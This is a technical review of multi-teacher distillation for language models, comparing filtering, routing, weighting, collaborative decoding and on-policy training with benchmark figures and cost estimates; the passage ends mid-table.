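Rejection sampling means throwing away wrong answers. Guha and colleagues found no benefit from it, while Xie and colleagues found a clear one.

In its main maths experiment, OpenThoughts generated 63,200 answers and cut them to 31,600 in several ways. Students trained on a random half averaged 41.6, and those trained only on answers that GPT-4o-mini judged correct averaged 40.0. A student trained on all 63,200 averaged 41.9. Some filters did slightly better for programming and science, but none beat using all the answers by enough to justify a smaller dataset.

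In Xie and colleagues' study, the teachers were specialists trained from the same checkpoint as the student. For each question, the researchers kept at most one response, and only if it earned full marks from an automatic check. They measured recovery, the share of the teachers' improvement over the checkpoint that the student achieved. If the checkpoint scores 40, the teachers 60 and the student 58, recovery is 90%. Keeping only successful responses raised a fine-tuned student's recovery by 6.5 percentage points on a mixture of maths, instruction following and database queries, and by 7.0 points on a mixture of three agent tasks.

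These figures are relative to the teachers' improvement over the checkpoint, not points on a test. On the validation tasks, that improvement averaged about 17 points in the first mixture and 47 in the second. The gains from filtering therefore come to roughly 1.1 and 3.3 points on a test, much closer to the OpenThoughts results.

Xie and colleagues also repeated four earlier studies with filtered and unfiltered responses. In one, the score rose by 7.0 points, but the teachers' data and the amount of training also changed, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of filtering. The table shows the other three with the rest of the evidence.

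| Study | Task | How the researchers checked responses | Student | Change in score from filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guha and colleagues | Maths | GPT-4o-mini's judgement | 7 billion parameters | −1.6 |
| Guha and colleagues | Programming | Tests written by GPT-4o-mini | 7 billion | −2.3 |
| Guha and colleagues | An earlier dataset, mostly maths | Known answers, tests and a model's judgement | 7 billion | −3.1 |
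| Guha and colleagues | The same earlier dataset | Known answers, tests and a model's judgement | 32 billion | +2.4 |
| Xie and colleagues | School maths | Known answers | 2 billion | −0.8 |
| Xie and colleagues | Competition maths | Known answers | 4 billion | +0.6 |
| Xie and colleagues | Maths, instructions, databases | Automatic check | 8 billion | about +1.1 |
| Xie and colleagues | Three agent tasks | Success at the task | 8 billion | about +3.3 |
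| Xie and colleagues | Household agent | Success at the task | 3 billion | +4.4 |

Filtering helped most on agent tasks and made little difference on maths. The household result is fairly noisy, since each of the two scores behind it varied by about 2.6 points between runs, but it is consistent with the result for the three agent tasks.

One likely reason for the difference is that a maths trace with a wrong answer can still contain thousands of tokens of sound reasoning, and the answer itself contributes almost nothing to the loss. When an agent fails, however, the student learns to repeat a whole series of actions that did not achieve the goal. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

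The quality of the check probably matters too. GPT-4o-mini is much weaker at mathematics than R1, and it had to judge R1's answers without knowing the solutions. Suppose the teacher is right 70% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. The developer then loses 22% of the data, and the share of wrong answers falls only from 30% to 19%.

Filtering also makes the dataset easier, because it rejects more of the responses to hard questions. At R1's success rates on the easiest and hardest maths questions, an even mixture of the two would become about 57% easy and 43% hard. This works against the earlier selection of hard questions. Strict checks can also reject responses just because the checking program can't parse them. When Guha and colleagues replaced a model's judgement with a program that compares final answers, their earlier dataset shrank from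 114,000 examples to 83,000, and the student's MATH500 score, measured with the same grader, fell from 89.0 to 82.2. Removing proof questions, which have no final answer to compare, lowered the average by 2.5 points.

The student's starting point may explain the rest. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to learn to reason at length, which a model can learn even from failed traces, whereas Xie and colleagues' students already resembled their teachers and mainly had to learn which behaviour succeeds. This would also fit the results from the earlier OpenThoughts dataset, where filtering hurt the 7-billion-parameter student and helped the 32-billion-parameter one. Two students are weak evidence, though.

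On balance, developers should remove failed agent runs. For maths and programming, they should remove wrong answers only if they have a reliable check, such as a known solution or tests written by a person. They should then ask the failed questions again so that the hard ones stay in the dataset. They should not filter responses with a judge weaker than the teachers.

There is more reason to check responses when there are several teachers, although neither study tried it with unrelated models answering the same questions. If all the remaining answers are correct, most of the disagreement between teachers that the student would otherwise average is gone. Checking also shows which questions each teacher can solve, and the developer needs this information to route questions between them.

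When there is no reliable way to check responses, the most common answer can sometimes be used in place of the correct one. Guha and colleagues had R1 classify 2,000 US Supreme Court opinions as liberal, conservative or neither, five times each. A student trained on the responses that matched R1's majority answer was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 82.8% for a student trained on the responses that matched experts' labels. R1 was right 73.9% of the time. The experiment didn't include a student trained on unfiltered responses, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from filtering.

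### The finished dataset

The last step in OpenThoughts was to compare teachers. With maths questions, students averaged 44.2 when QwQ-32B wrote the answers and 41.6 when R1 did. With programming questions, the scores were 44.2 and 42.3. R1 was the slightly stronger model, averaging 65.3 on 12 tests against QwQ's 64.2.

The project came closest to using two teachers in a trial where Claude 3.7 answered the programming questions and R1 answered the rest. The student scored 32.3 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 34.1 when R1 answered everything. The difference is too small to show much about mixing teachers.

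In another experiment, two programming datasets produced students that scored 47.3 and 36.7 on the science test GPQA Diamond. When the researchers added the same science data to each dataset, both students scored 52.7. A developer who plans to use one teacher for programming and another for science can therefore largely ignore the programming teacher's side effects on science. The finished mixture still needs testing, because both students' scores on LiveCodeBench fell from about 45 to 20 after the science data was added. Their other programming scores barely changed, and the researchers do not explain why.

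The final dataset has 1.2 million examples: 850,000 in maths, 250,000 in programming and 100,000 in science. QwQ-32B generated all the answers, 16 for each question, so there are about 75,000 questions. Guha and colleagues did not filter the answers.

| Model | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench, June 2024 to January 2025 | GPQA Diamond | Average of 12 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before training | 8.0 | 16.3 | 24.6 | 24.0 |
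| DeepSeek's own 7-billion-parameter student of R1 | 38.0 | 34.5 | 33.2 | 42.9 |
| OpenThinker3-7B, trained on the final dataset | 53.3 | 51.7 | 53.7 | 55.3 |
| QwQ-32B, the teacher | 62.7 | 67.2 | 65.0 | 64.2 |

The researchers didn't use AIME 2025 or this part of LiveCodeBench to make any earlier decisions, so those gains don't come from tuning the method to the tests. The comparison with DeepSeek's student model is less exact because that model started from a different version of Qwen and was trained on 800,000 examples.

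The student also became less safe. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the share of responses with the worst rating rose from 14.5% before training to 55.5% after. The dataset contained no examples meant to teach safe behaviour. Checking answers for correctness would not have revealed the problem, so a developer has to test for refusals separately.

### What it costs

Suppose a developer copies the scale of Yang and colleagues' study, with 5,000 questions, 11 teachers and three samples per question:

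5,000 × 11 × 3 = 165,000 traces

At an assumed 8,000 tokens per trace, 165,000 traces come to 1.32 billion tokens, or 120 million per teacher. In 2025, Guha and colleagues paid DeepSeek roughly $300 for each set of 31,600 answers, or just under one cent per answer. At that rate, the 165,000 traces would cost about $1,570.

Prices vary widely between models and change often, so the prices in this table are only examples. To update the estimate, a developer can multiply the current price per million output tokens by 1,320 for the whole job or by 120 for one teacher.

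| Price per million output tokens | One teacher | All 11 teachers |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $60 | $660 |
| $2 | $240 | $2,640 |
| $10 | $1,200 | $13,200 |
| $25 | $3,000 | $33,000 |

Ten teachers at $2 and one at $25 would cost $5,400 in total, with more than half going to the expensive teacher. If that teacher does not return its reasoning, the developer may also be paying for tokens it never receives.

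The alternative is to run open models on rented hardware. Guha and colleagues used 22,000 GPU-hours to produce their 1.2 million answers with QwQ-32B, or about 66 GPU-seconds per answer. A model of that size would need roughly 2,100 GPU-hours to produce 165,000 answers, after adjusting for their shorter traces.

Collection takes a larger share of the compute for agent tasks, because the teacher has to act in a live environment. Xie and colleagues spent 45 GPU-hours collecting the agent data for their 8-billion-parameter student and 18 on a full fine-tuning run. For the mixture with maths and instructions, collection took about 14 GPU-hours and training took 26. However, the developer only has to collect the data once and can reuse it in every later run.

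The developer also pays for the responses it rejects. If 70% pass the check, each response it keeps costs 1.43 times as much, and 115,500 of the 165,000 traces remain.

The easiest way to save money is to screen every candidate on a small sample and collect the full set only from the best. Screening 11 teachers on 200 questions each takes 2,200 traces. Collecting three samples for all 5,000 questions from the best three teachers adds 45,000. The total is about 378 million tokens, 29% of the amount needed to collect the full set from all 11.

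## Combining the teachers' responses into one training set

A developer with several teachers may have a dozen or more answers to each question. The simplest option is to train on all of them. Most alternatives cut them down to one per question, and the most elaborate has the teachers write a new response together.

### Picking one trace out of 33

Yang and colleagues' 11 teachers each wrote three traces for every maths problem, so each problem had 33 candidates. The researchers picked one per problem and trained the five students on the resulting 5,000 traces. They compared random selection with several other methods, including an AI judge's quality ratings and the rank-surprisal ratio, which measures how well a text suits the student. They also trained every student on 55,000 traces, one from each teacher for every problem. The table gives average scores on the four maths tests.

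| Student | Random pick | AI judge's pick | Pick by rank-surprisal ratio | Pool of 55,000 | QwQ-32B's traces only | Best single teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-14B | 70.2 | 73.4 | 78.6 | 72.7 | 77.4 | 77.4 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 53.9 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 58.9 | 61.2 | 61.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 45.7 | 51.8 | 53.2 | 54.2 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 27.9 | 32.8 | 34.8 | 35.3 | 33.0 | 34.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1 | 25.6 | 28.5 | 41.5 | 27.1 | 28.2 |

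Picking responses at random worked about as well as using an average teacher. Each student scored 0.4 to 1.3 points below the mean of its 11 single-teacher results, so variety alone brought no benefit.

For four of the students, traces picked by the ratio led to scores 0.3 to 1.2 points higher than traces from the best single teacher. The exception was Qwen-3-4B, which scored 61.4 with the selected traces and 61.9 with traces from Qwen-3-4B-Thinking alone. The comparison is demanding because a developer could be sure which teacher was best only after training the student on each of the 11 separately.

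Still, much of the result comes from one teacher, QwQ-32B, which suits all five students and generated 45% to 77% of the selected traces. Students trained on the selected traces scored only 0.2 to 1.8 points higher than when trained on QwQ-32B's traces alone.

Yang and colleagues repeated the test for two students with seven teachers, leaving out QwQ-32B and three others. With selected responses, Qwen-3-14B scored 76.8 and Qwen-2.5-7B scored 50.0. Both scored higher with the best of those seven teachers alone, at 77.2 and 52.0. Random picks gave 72.8 and 47.3, so selection still reduced the harm from the poorer teachers.

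Selection also discards most of the responses the developer pays to generate. The teachers generated about 1.5 billion tokens, and each student trained on one trace in 33. Using one candidate per teacher instead of three lowered the scores by 0.5 to 1 point, which left three of the five students below their best single-teacher result. Discarding wrong answers before applying the ratio slightly lowered four students' scores, which fits the earlier evidence that filtering helps little with maths.

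Training on the pool of 55,000 traces gave three students their best scores, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 13 points higher with the pool than with the selected traces. Yang and colleagues suggest that this model had seen little reasoning before and needed more examples. Qwen-3-14B scored 5.9 points lower with the pool, even though the pool was 11 times as large.

The study did not test 11 traces per problem from QwQ-32B alone. Guha and colleagues found that repeated samples from one teacher make good training data, so Llama's gain may come from more text rather than more teachers.

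### Does pooling blur the student?

*Multi-Teacher Distillation*, the abstract of a 2024 NeurIPS workshop talk, describes a more basic problem with pooling. Training on the union of several teachers' outputs may not work well because the usual training loss tends to produce a smooth distribution, which spreads probability widely. The proposed remedy, called ensemble-then-distill, is to combine the teachers' outputs first and train the student on the result.

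Suppose a solution has two steps, and each step can follow method A or method B. Half the teachers always write AA and the other half BB. A student too simple to take its first step into account when writing the second will learn that A and B are equally likely at each step. It will write AA, AB, BA and BB a quarter of the time each, so half of its solutions will switch methods midway, which none of its teachers did.

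*Ensemble Distillation for Unsupervised Constituency Parsing* (2023) measured this effect using entropy in models that work out the grammatical structure of sentences. Entropy is higher when a model spreads its probability over more options. The student's entropy was 11.42 after training on the union of the teachers' outputs and 4.93 after training on their combined output. In natural logarithms, 11.42 corresponds to an even spread over about 91,000 options, and 4.93 to an even spread over about 140. The student trained on the union also parsed less accurately.

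Language models probably don't suffer as badly, because the words they generate first largely determine which teacher they follow. If limited capacity were the main problem, the smallest students should also lose the most from pooling. In Yang and colleagues' results, the 3-billion-parameter student did best with the pool, while the 14-billion-parameter student did much worse with it than with selected traces. These results aren't conclusive, because the extra text in the pool could have hidden some blurring in the small student.

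A cheap precaution when pooling is to label each prompt with its teacher, as TinyLLM does.

### Routing by language

If the teachers have different specialities, the developer can assign each prompt to a teacher before paying for any responses. This is convenient when the teachers specialise in different languages, because a prompt's language is easy to identify.

Odumakinde, D’souza and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Arbitration*, fine-tuned Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model from the company Cohere, on 10,000 prompts translated into seven languages. They compared three ways of routing the prompts:

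- *Fixed routing* sends each prompt to a model chosen in advance for its language. The researchers trained these specialists themselves, on groups of related languages.
- *Reward-based routing* has all nine models in a pool answer every prompt. A reward model, trained to rate answers, then picks the best one.
- *Learned routing* uses a small model that reads only the prompt and predicts which teacher would get the highest rating. Only that teacher answers.

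GPT-4 compared the students' answers to open-ended prompts. Each cell in the table shows how often the routed student won and lost, and the remaining comparisons were ties. Gemma 2 was the best single teacher.

| Routing method | Against a student trained with random routing | Against a student trained on Gemma 2 alone | Answers to generate per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 52.7% to 29.8% | 47.9% to 42.2% | 1 |
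| Reward-based | 56.2% to 25.6% | 49.3% to 38.5% | 9 |
| Learned | 46.4% to 33.0% | 45.0% to 43.6% | 1, after training the router |

All three methods clearly beat random routing, but only reward-based routing had a comfortable lead over the best single teacher. Learned routing was only slightly ahead of that teacher, and its students wrote 243 tokens per answer on average, compared with about 141 for the student trained on Gemma 2. Automatic judges often prefer longer answers, so the extra length may explain even that small lead.

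On three multiple-choice tests, which don't reward length, the differences were small. The student averaged 58.4 before training, 59.0 with single teachers, 59.1 with random routing, and between 59.3 and 59.9 with the three routing methods, of which fixed routing did best.

Routing helped more in languages with less training data. In Turkish and Ukrainian, students trained with reward-based routing outperformed the single-teacher students by 19.2 percentage points on average, compared with 13.2 points in the other five languages. The study did not include languages with very little data, where there may be no good teacher to choose.

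The reward model's choices show why a developer should test specialists before relying on them. It chose Llama 3 for 60% of the English answers and Aya 23 for 53% of the Arabic ones. A model built for Chinese supplied 31% of the Chinese answers, but one built for Turkish supplied only 0.6% of the Turkish answers, so a developer who sent it every Turkish prompt based on its description would almost never have gotten the best answer.

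The learned router takes little computation to use but a lot to train. Odumakinde and colleagues trained it on 60,419 prompts that the teachers had answered. If all nine teachers answered every prompt, the router needed about 614,000 answers in total, including those for the students' training set, compared with 630,000 for reward-based routing. The saving becomes substantial only on a larger scale, such as the 1.36 million prompts in the study's final experiment.

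### Routing by who is right

For example, routing by domain sends every chemistry question to the chemistry teacher. *MOPD-Router* (2026) calls this "reliable but coarse". A specialist gets some questions in its own field wrong, and a teacher from another field sometimes gets them right.

In *Learn from Whoever Is Right*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They trained one teacher each for chemistry, materials science and physics, all from the same model, and had all three answer every training question. The teacher for the question's own subject was right 52.9% of the time. At least one of the three was right 65.7% of the time, so for about a quarter of the questions that the matching teacher missed, at least one of the others was right. On physics questions, the chemistry teacher was more accurate than the physics teacher. But the questions were multiple choice,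 so some of the other teachers' correct answers must be lucky guesses.

Their method, MT-SDPO, lets a teacher help with a question only if its own answer was correct. Unlike in the other methods here, the student writes the responses. The student makes eight attempts at each question, and a program checks them against the known answer. The teachers that answered correctly write comments on each failed attempt, and a filter removes comments that reveal the answer. A slowly updated copy of the student then reads the remaining comments, along with a successful attempt if there is one, and computes new probabilities for each token of the student's attempt. The student trains to match those probabilities without seeing the comments.

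The researchers compared MT-SDPO with a version that sent failed attempts to the matching teacher even when that teacher had answered incorrectly. The table shows average accuracy over the three subjects.

| Student | Before this training | Routing by domain | Routing by correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52.4 | 48.5 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.9 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | 64.2 | 67.1 |
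| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.8 | 51.5 | 52.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 56.4 | 59.9 | 62.0 |

Routing by correct answer was better for four students and tied for the fifth, but three of the five scored lower after training than before. The routing may not have caused these drops, because the same training without any teachers lowered the scores of all five. Qwen3-8B gained mostly in chemistry, its weakest subject, where its score rose from 49.3 to 67.9.

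He and colleagues also tested how much each part of the rule contributed, using Qwen3-8B:

| Teachers allowed to comment | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three, right or wrong | 60.6 |
| The matching teacher, right or wrong | 64.2 |
| The matching teacher, only if right | 65.1 |
| One teacher from any subject that was right | 66.1 |
| All teachers that were right | 67.1 |

Using all three teachers' unchecked answers was worse than using only the matching teacher's, and worse than not doing this training at all. When the answers were checked, using more teachers helped. The one-point steps are too small to trust individually, since each of the test's 237 questions is worth about 0.4 points. The 6.5-point gap between using all the teachers and using only those that were right is much stronger evidence.

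The same rule is easy to apply to a fixed training set. For each question, the developer keeps the responses with the right answer, whichever teacher wrote them, and picks one of them. For 34% of the questions, none of the teachers in this study could give the right answer, so the developer would have to drop those questions, sample new responses to them or find another teacher. With a router like the one in Jin and colleagues' study, the developer wouldn't have to generate every teacher's answers, but the router can pick the wrong teacher.

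### Weighting the teachers during training

Instead of picking one response, a developer can train on all of them and give some more influence. COMPACT, the method in *The Whole Is Greater Than the Sum of Its Parts*, does this separately for every question. With four teachers, the loss is

loss = α₁L₁ + α₂L₂ + α₃L₃ + α₄L₄

where Lₖ is the student's loss on teacher k's response and αₖ is that teacher's weight. If the weights are all equal, this is pooling. If one weight is 1 and the others are 0, it is routing.

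The weights depend on three quantities, all of which come from the student itself:

- *Information gain* is high if reading the teacher's reasoning makes the student more confident of the known answer. Gains at words such as "therefore" count for more.
- *Consensus* is high if the student's internal representation of the response resembles its representations of the other teachers' responses.
- *Difficulty* is the average surprisal of the response.

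COMPACT puts the three on a common scale and combines them:

scoreₖ = β₁ × information gain + β₂ × consensus − β₃ × difficulty

αₖ = exp(scoreₖ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ / τ)

The β values set the importance of each quantity, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour the highest-scoring teacher. If τ is 1 and four teachers have scores of 1, 0, 0 and −1, their weights are 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07. The weights change as the student learns, so a response that was too hard at first can get more weight later.

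The teachers were QwQ-32B and three models with about 70 billion parameters. COMPACT raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 77.2 to 82.7 on MATH500. Although the training was on maths, the model's score on the science test GPQA Diamond also rose, from 30.3 to 46.4. A method that trained a separate student on each teacher and averaged the students' parameters reached 81.6 on MATH500 and 37.9 on GPQA Diamond. For the 1.5-billion-parameter student, a method in which the teachers review each other's work scored higher than COMPACT on MATH500 (58.1 against 56.2).

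These comparisons are only suggestive, because each rival method kept its original training settings. Within COMPACT, giving the teachers equal weights produced lower and less stable scores. Removing information gain caused the largest drop on tasks unlike the training data, 9.65% in relative terms. Without it, the student learned mostly from the two ordinary chat models, whose text was easy to predict, and little from the two reasoning models.

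The consensus term could be harmful when teachers make the same mistake, as large models often do, because it would then give the one correct response less weight. Calculating the weights also requires running the student on every teacher's response throughout training, and measuring information gain requires a known answer.

If the developer has the teachers' token probabilities, the weight given to each teacher can vary within a response. *MOPD-Router* weights every teacher at each token of the student's text, using signals such as how much a specialist teacher differs from the model it was trained from.

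### Writing one trace together

The methods so far use each response unchanged, so they cannot combine one teacher's good setup of a problem with another teacher's good finish.

Yun, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Long-CoT Reasoning through Collaborative Stepwise Multi-Teacher Decoding*, built a method that can. It is called CoRD, and its teachers were QwQ-32B, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus and R1-Qwen-32B, a model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. It works as follows:

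1. Each teacher receives the question and a prompt that makes it divide its reasoning into marked steps.

2. Each teacher writes its own version of the next step. All of them continue from the same text, whoever wrote it.

3. A scoring model reads the text so far, including the new step, and calculates how well it predicts the known answer. For an answer made of the tokens a₁ to a_M, the score is

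   score = [p(a₁) × p(a₂) × … × p(a_M)]^(1/M)

   where each p is the token's probability given the reasoning and the earlier answer tokens. If a two-token answer has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the score is the square root of 0.36, or 0.6.

4. CoRD keeps the four partial traces with the highest scores. The three teachers then extend each of these, which gives 12 candidates, and CoRD again keeps the best four. This procedure is a beam search with a beam of four.

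5. The process continues until the reasoning is finished or reaches 16,384 tokens. The teacher that wrote the last step then writes the final answer.

Keeping four traces matters because a useful step, such as finding an error and starting again, may lower a trace's score at first. The student scored 79.6 on AIME 2024 when CoRD kept four traces at each step, and 76.7 when it kept only the best one.

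Yun and colleagues compared CoRD with two simpler methods on 817 difficult maths problems. In whole-trace selection, each teacher wrote four complete traces, and the researchers kept the one with the highest score. In merging, GPT-5-mini wrote a single trace based on the teachers' complete traces. The table shows the results for the largest student, R1-Qwen-32B, averaged over 16 runs.

| Training data | Traces with the right answer | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
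|---|---|---|---|
| None (student before training) | | 71.6 | 53.8 |
| Whole-trace selection | 84.8% | 75.0 | 62.1 |
| Whole-trace selection, twice as many candidates | 90.3% | 74.6 | 63.8 |
| Merging by GPT-5-mini | 91.2% | 12.7 | 9.0 |
| Merging by DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 96.2% | 17.3 | 12.9 |
| CoRD | 93.1% | 79.6 | 70.2 |
| Best teacher (Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus) | | 78.9 | 67.9 |

The student trained with CoRD beat whole-trace selection by 4.6 points on AIME 2024 and 8.1 on AIME 2025. It beat the best teacher on AIME 2024 by only 0.7 points, about a fifth of a problem, so the two are effectively tied there.

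CoRD took 289 seconds per question on four GPUs, compared with 168 for whole-trace selection. Doubling the number of candidates increased selection's time to 337 seconds but hardly improved its results, so the extra computing time does not explain CoRD's advantage.

### Why the merged traces ruined the student

GPT-5-mini's merged traces had the right answer 91.2% of the time, more often than the traces that whole-trace selection kept. But the student trained on the merged traces lost almost 59 points on AIME 2024.

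The teachers' traces for one problem came to nearly 30,000 tokens, and GPT-5-mini compressed them into short solutions. The student could already reason at length, but five passes through hundreds of these solutions evidently taught it to answer briefly, which fails on problems as hard as those in AIME. On the easier MATH500, its score fell much less, from 92.1 to 72.3.

A model that merges finished traces can copy the answer without including the work that leads to it, so checking the answer can't show whether the reasoning supports it. Given the merged reasoning, the scoring model gave the right answer an average score of 0.22, compared with 0.65 for the traces from whole-trace selection.

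Switching to a better merging model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, didn't fix this. It produced more right answers, but the student still scored only 17.3. Yun and colleagues suspect that current models can't reliably combine so much text into another long trace. Short explanations contain less detail that merging could lose, and in Jin and colleagues' study, using GPT-4 to merge them made almost no difference.

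### What CoRD depends on

R1-Qwen-32B was both the student and one of the three teachers, so it had written some of its own training data. This probably made the data easier to learn, and it makes the result a less impressive example of learning from stronger models. But students that were not teachers also improved. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter student rose from 51.3 to 60.8 and the 14-billion-parameter student from 68.1 to 74.8. An 8-billion-parameter Llama student rose from 46.5 to 54.0. All of these students had already been distilled from R1, so it is unclear how well CoRD would work for a model that had not yet learned to reason at length.

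The study provides unusually direct evidence that several teachers can be better than one. When three different teachers wrote the steps, the student scored 79.6 and 70.2 on the two AIME tests, compared with 75.8 and 64.4 when QwQ-32B wrote them all at three different temperatures. The other two teachers did worse than QwQ-32B when used alone. But with whole-trace selection, using three teachers instead of QwQ-32B alone changed the scores by less than one point.

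CoRD took most of the early steps, which set up the problem, from QwQ-32B and R1-Qwen-32B, and more of the late ones from Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus.

CoRD needs a known answer to every question, and requests such as a story or personal advice have no such answer to predict. It has worked with answers longer than a number. Yun and colleagues also used it on biomedical questions with written reference answers, where the student's score rose from 86.0 to 91.8, compared with 88.4 for whole-trace selection.

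The scoring model must also be strong. The main experiments used QwQ-32B for scoring. With R1-Qwen-32B instead, the student's score on AIME 2024 fell to 68.5, below its score before training. The teachers must also be able to continue reasoning that another model began, which rules out most closed models.

### Choosing a method

The table shows what each method requires with three teachers.

| Method | Responses to generate per question | Needs known answers | Works if teachers hide their reasoning |
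|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 3 | No | Yes |
| Selection by rank-surprisal ratio | 3 or more | No | Yes |
| Routing by language or domain | 1 | No | Yes |
| Routing by correct answer | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Weighting with COMPACT | 3 | Yes | Yes, using their visible explanations |
| CoRD | About 12, written step by step | Yes | No |

The first alternative is to use only one teacher. If a pilot run shows that one teacher is good on every kind of question, the evidence from maths suggests that mixing in others will add a point or two at most. The developer could instead spend the money on more questions, or on more responses from that teacher.

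If the teachers are good at different languages or subjects, routing is the natural choice and costs the least. The developer should base the routes on a few hundred test answers in each language or subject rather than on what the models were built for. When answers are easy to check, it is worth having every teacher try the questions the assigned teacher gets wrong.

If the teachers cover the same topics and none is clearly better than the rest, selecting one response per question is safer than picking at random. Pooling all the responses makes sense mainly for a student that has had little training on reasoning, such as Llama-3.1-8B, and only if the developer can accommodate the longer training. A short trial of both methods would be worthwhile, since the better choice varied between students.

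CoRD suits a small set of hard problems with known answers, where each trace is worth the extra computing, provided all the teachers are open models. For a million easier questions, that computing would be hard to justify. COMPACT is harder to recommend until someone compares it with training on a single good teacher's responses under the same settings.

Having another model merge finished reasoning traces is the one method to avoid. A developer who tries it anyway should compare the merged traces' length with that of the originals before training.

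## Training the student on the responses

Plain fine-tuning on recorded responses needs less access to the teachers than almost any other training method. In the most careful comparison so far, it also worked about as well as on-policy distillation, the much more expensive method that several leading developers use.

Fine-tuning has a theoretical weakness. During training, the student predicts each next token of text that a teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. This mismatch should matter most in long tasks. If an agent has a 1% chance at each step of doing something its teacher never did, about 40% of its 50-step episodes will contain at least one such step, and the training data may contain no example of how to recover. On-policy distillation avoids this problem because the student writes the training text and the teacher scores it.

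### What the student minimises

At one position in a response, let p(k) be the student's probability for token k and q(k) the teacher's. The losses at that position are

plain fine-tuning: − log p(y), where y is the token the teacher wrote

matching probabilities on the teacher's text: Σₖ q(k) log(q(k) / p(k))

on-policy distillation, on the student's text: Σₖ p(k) log(p(k) / q(k))

The second and third formulas are the forward and reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. Both compare the same two sets of probabilities, but they penalise different errors. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and a small student can produce only one of two approximations. The first spreads its probability as 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and the second concentrates it as 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The forward divergence is lower for the first (0.31 against 1.13), so minimising it favours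 spreading. The reverse divergence is lower for the second (0.44 against 0.78), so minimising it favours concentrating. A student trained with the reverse version may lose some of the teacher's variety, but it will rarely write tokens that the teacher would almost never write.

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD) normally routes each question to one teacher:

loss = w₁ × (average divergence from teacher 1 on its questions) + w₂ × (average divergence from teacher 2 on its questions) + …

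If two teachers score the same text with equal weight, pooling trains the student towards the arithmetic mean of their probabilities, while the reverse divergence trains it towards the geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. When one teacher gives a word a probability of 0.5 and the other gives it 0.001, the arithmetic mean is 0.25 but the rescaled geometric mean is only 0.03.

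Full probabilities are also bulky. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model with about 500 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, so the teacher would have to send 152,000 numbers for each position. Reflection instead sends the teacher's much shorter internal representation of the position and reconstructs the probabilities on the machines that train the student.

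| Method | Who writes the training text | What the developer needs | Works with closed or unrelated teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | Teacher | The teacher's text | Yes |
| Matching probabilities | Teacher | Text, token probabilities and a shared vocabulary | Rarely |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Token probabilities for every new student response, and a shared vocabulary | Rarely |
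| Text-only on-policy training | Student | Example answers, scores or comments from the teacher | Yes |
| Weight merging | No one | Weights of teachers that share a starting checkpoint | No |

### A comparison with every method tuned

Xie and colleagues tested these methods on four student models: Qwen3-1.7B, Ministral-3-3B, Qwen3.5-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B. They used reinforcement learning to train specialist teachers from each student's own checkpoint. One mixture of teachers covered mathematics, instruction following and database queries, and the other covered household tasks, online shopping and database queries. They tried up to five learning rates for each combination of method, student and mixture, then tested the resulting models on eleven benchmarks, some outside the teachers' fields.

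The table averages the results over all eight combinations of student and mixture. Recovery is the share of the teachers' improvement that the student achieved. The GPU-hours are for the 8-billion-parameter student. In the hybrid method, the student writes each response but continues from a recorded teacher history, so the method needs no live environment.

| Method | Recovery | Change outside the teachers' fields (points) | GPU-hours, maths mixture | GPU-hours, agent mixture |
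|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 97.0% | −3.6 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| Matching probabilities | 97.0% | −4.0 | 51.9 | 25.6 |
| Hybrid | 96.6% | −3.3 | 161.4 | 355.8 |
| MOPD | 97.4% | −2.5 | 383.3 | 415.8 |

MOPD scored higher than plain fine-tuning on recovery, but the difference is smaller than the usual variation between repeated runs. It did somewhat less damage to the student's other abilities, though not in every case. It used 14.8 times as much training compute as plain fine-tuning on the first mixture and 23.1 times as much on the second.

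Most of that compute goes into generating the student's responses, which took between 86% and 96% of each training step's time. Scoring by the teachers took less than 3%. The ratios leave out the compute used to generate the teachers' recorded responses. Even if that compute is added only to fine-tuning's total, MOPD still uses about 10 and 7 times as much compute as fine-tuning. MOPD also needs new student responses for every learning rate a developer tries.

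The learning rate mattered more than the choice of method. For the largest student, fine-tuning's validation score varied by 8.5 points across the five rates on the first mixture and by 11.3 on the second. The best rates for the two methods that train on the teacher's text were about five times as high as those for the other two, so a study that uses one rate for all methods will put some at a disadvantage.

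Xie and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why training on the teacher's text need not be a handicap. If L is the forward divergence added up over a whole response, averaged over the teacher's responses, then

difference between the teacher's and student's success rates ≤ √(L / 2)

If L = 0.02, the student's success rate can be at most 10 percentage points below the teacher's, even though the student continues its own text. But a 10,000-token response meets this condition only if the divergence averages two millionths per token, so the case for fine-tuning on long reasoning depends on the experiments.

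The study also included a model trained by reinforcement learning on all the fields at once, without distillation. It recovered 98.6% on average and lost only 1.1 points elsewhere. A developer who has the resources for one large joint run may not need separate teachers, although changing one field could require retuning the whole run.

### Why earlier studies favoured on-policy training

Several papers had reported large advantages for on-policy distillation over fine-tuning. Xie and colleagues re-ran four of these comparisons with a tuned fine-tuning baseline and without the teachers' failed responses.

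| Study | Task | Fine-tuning, published | On-policy, published | Fine-tuning, re-run | On-policy, re-run |
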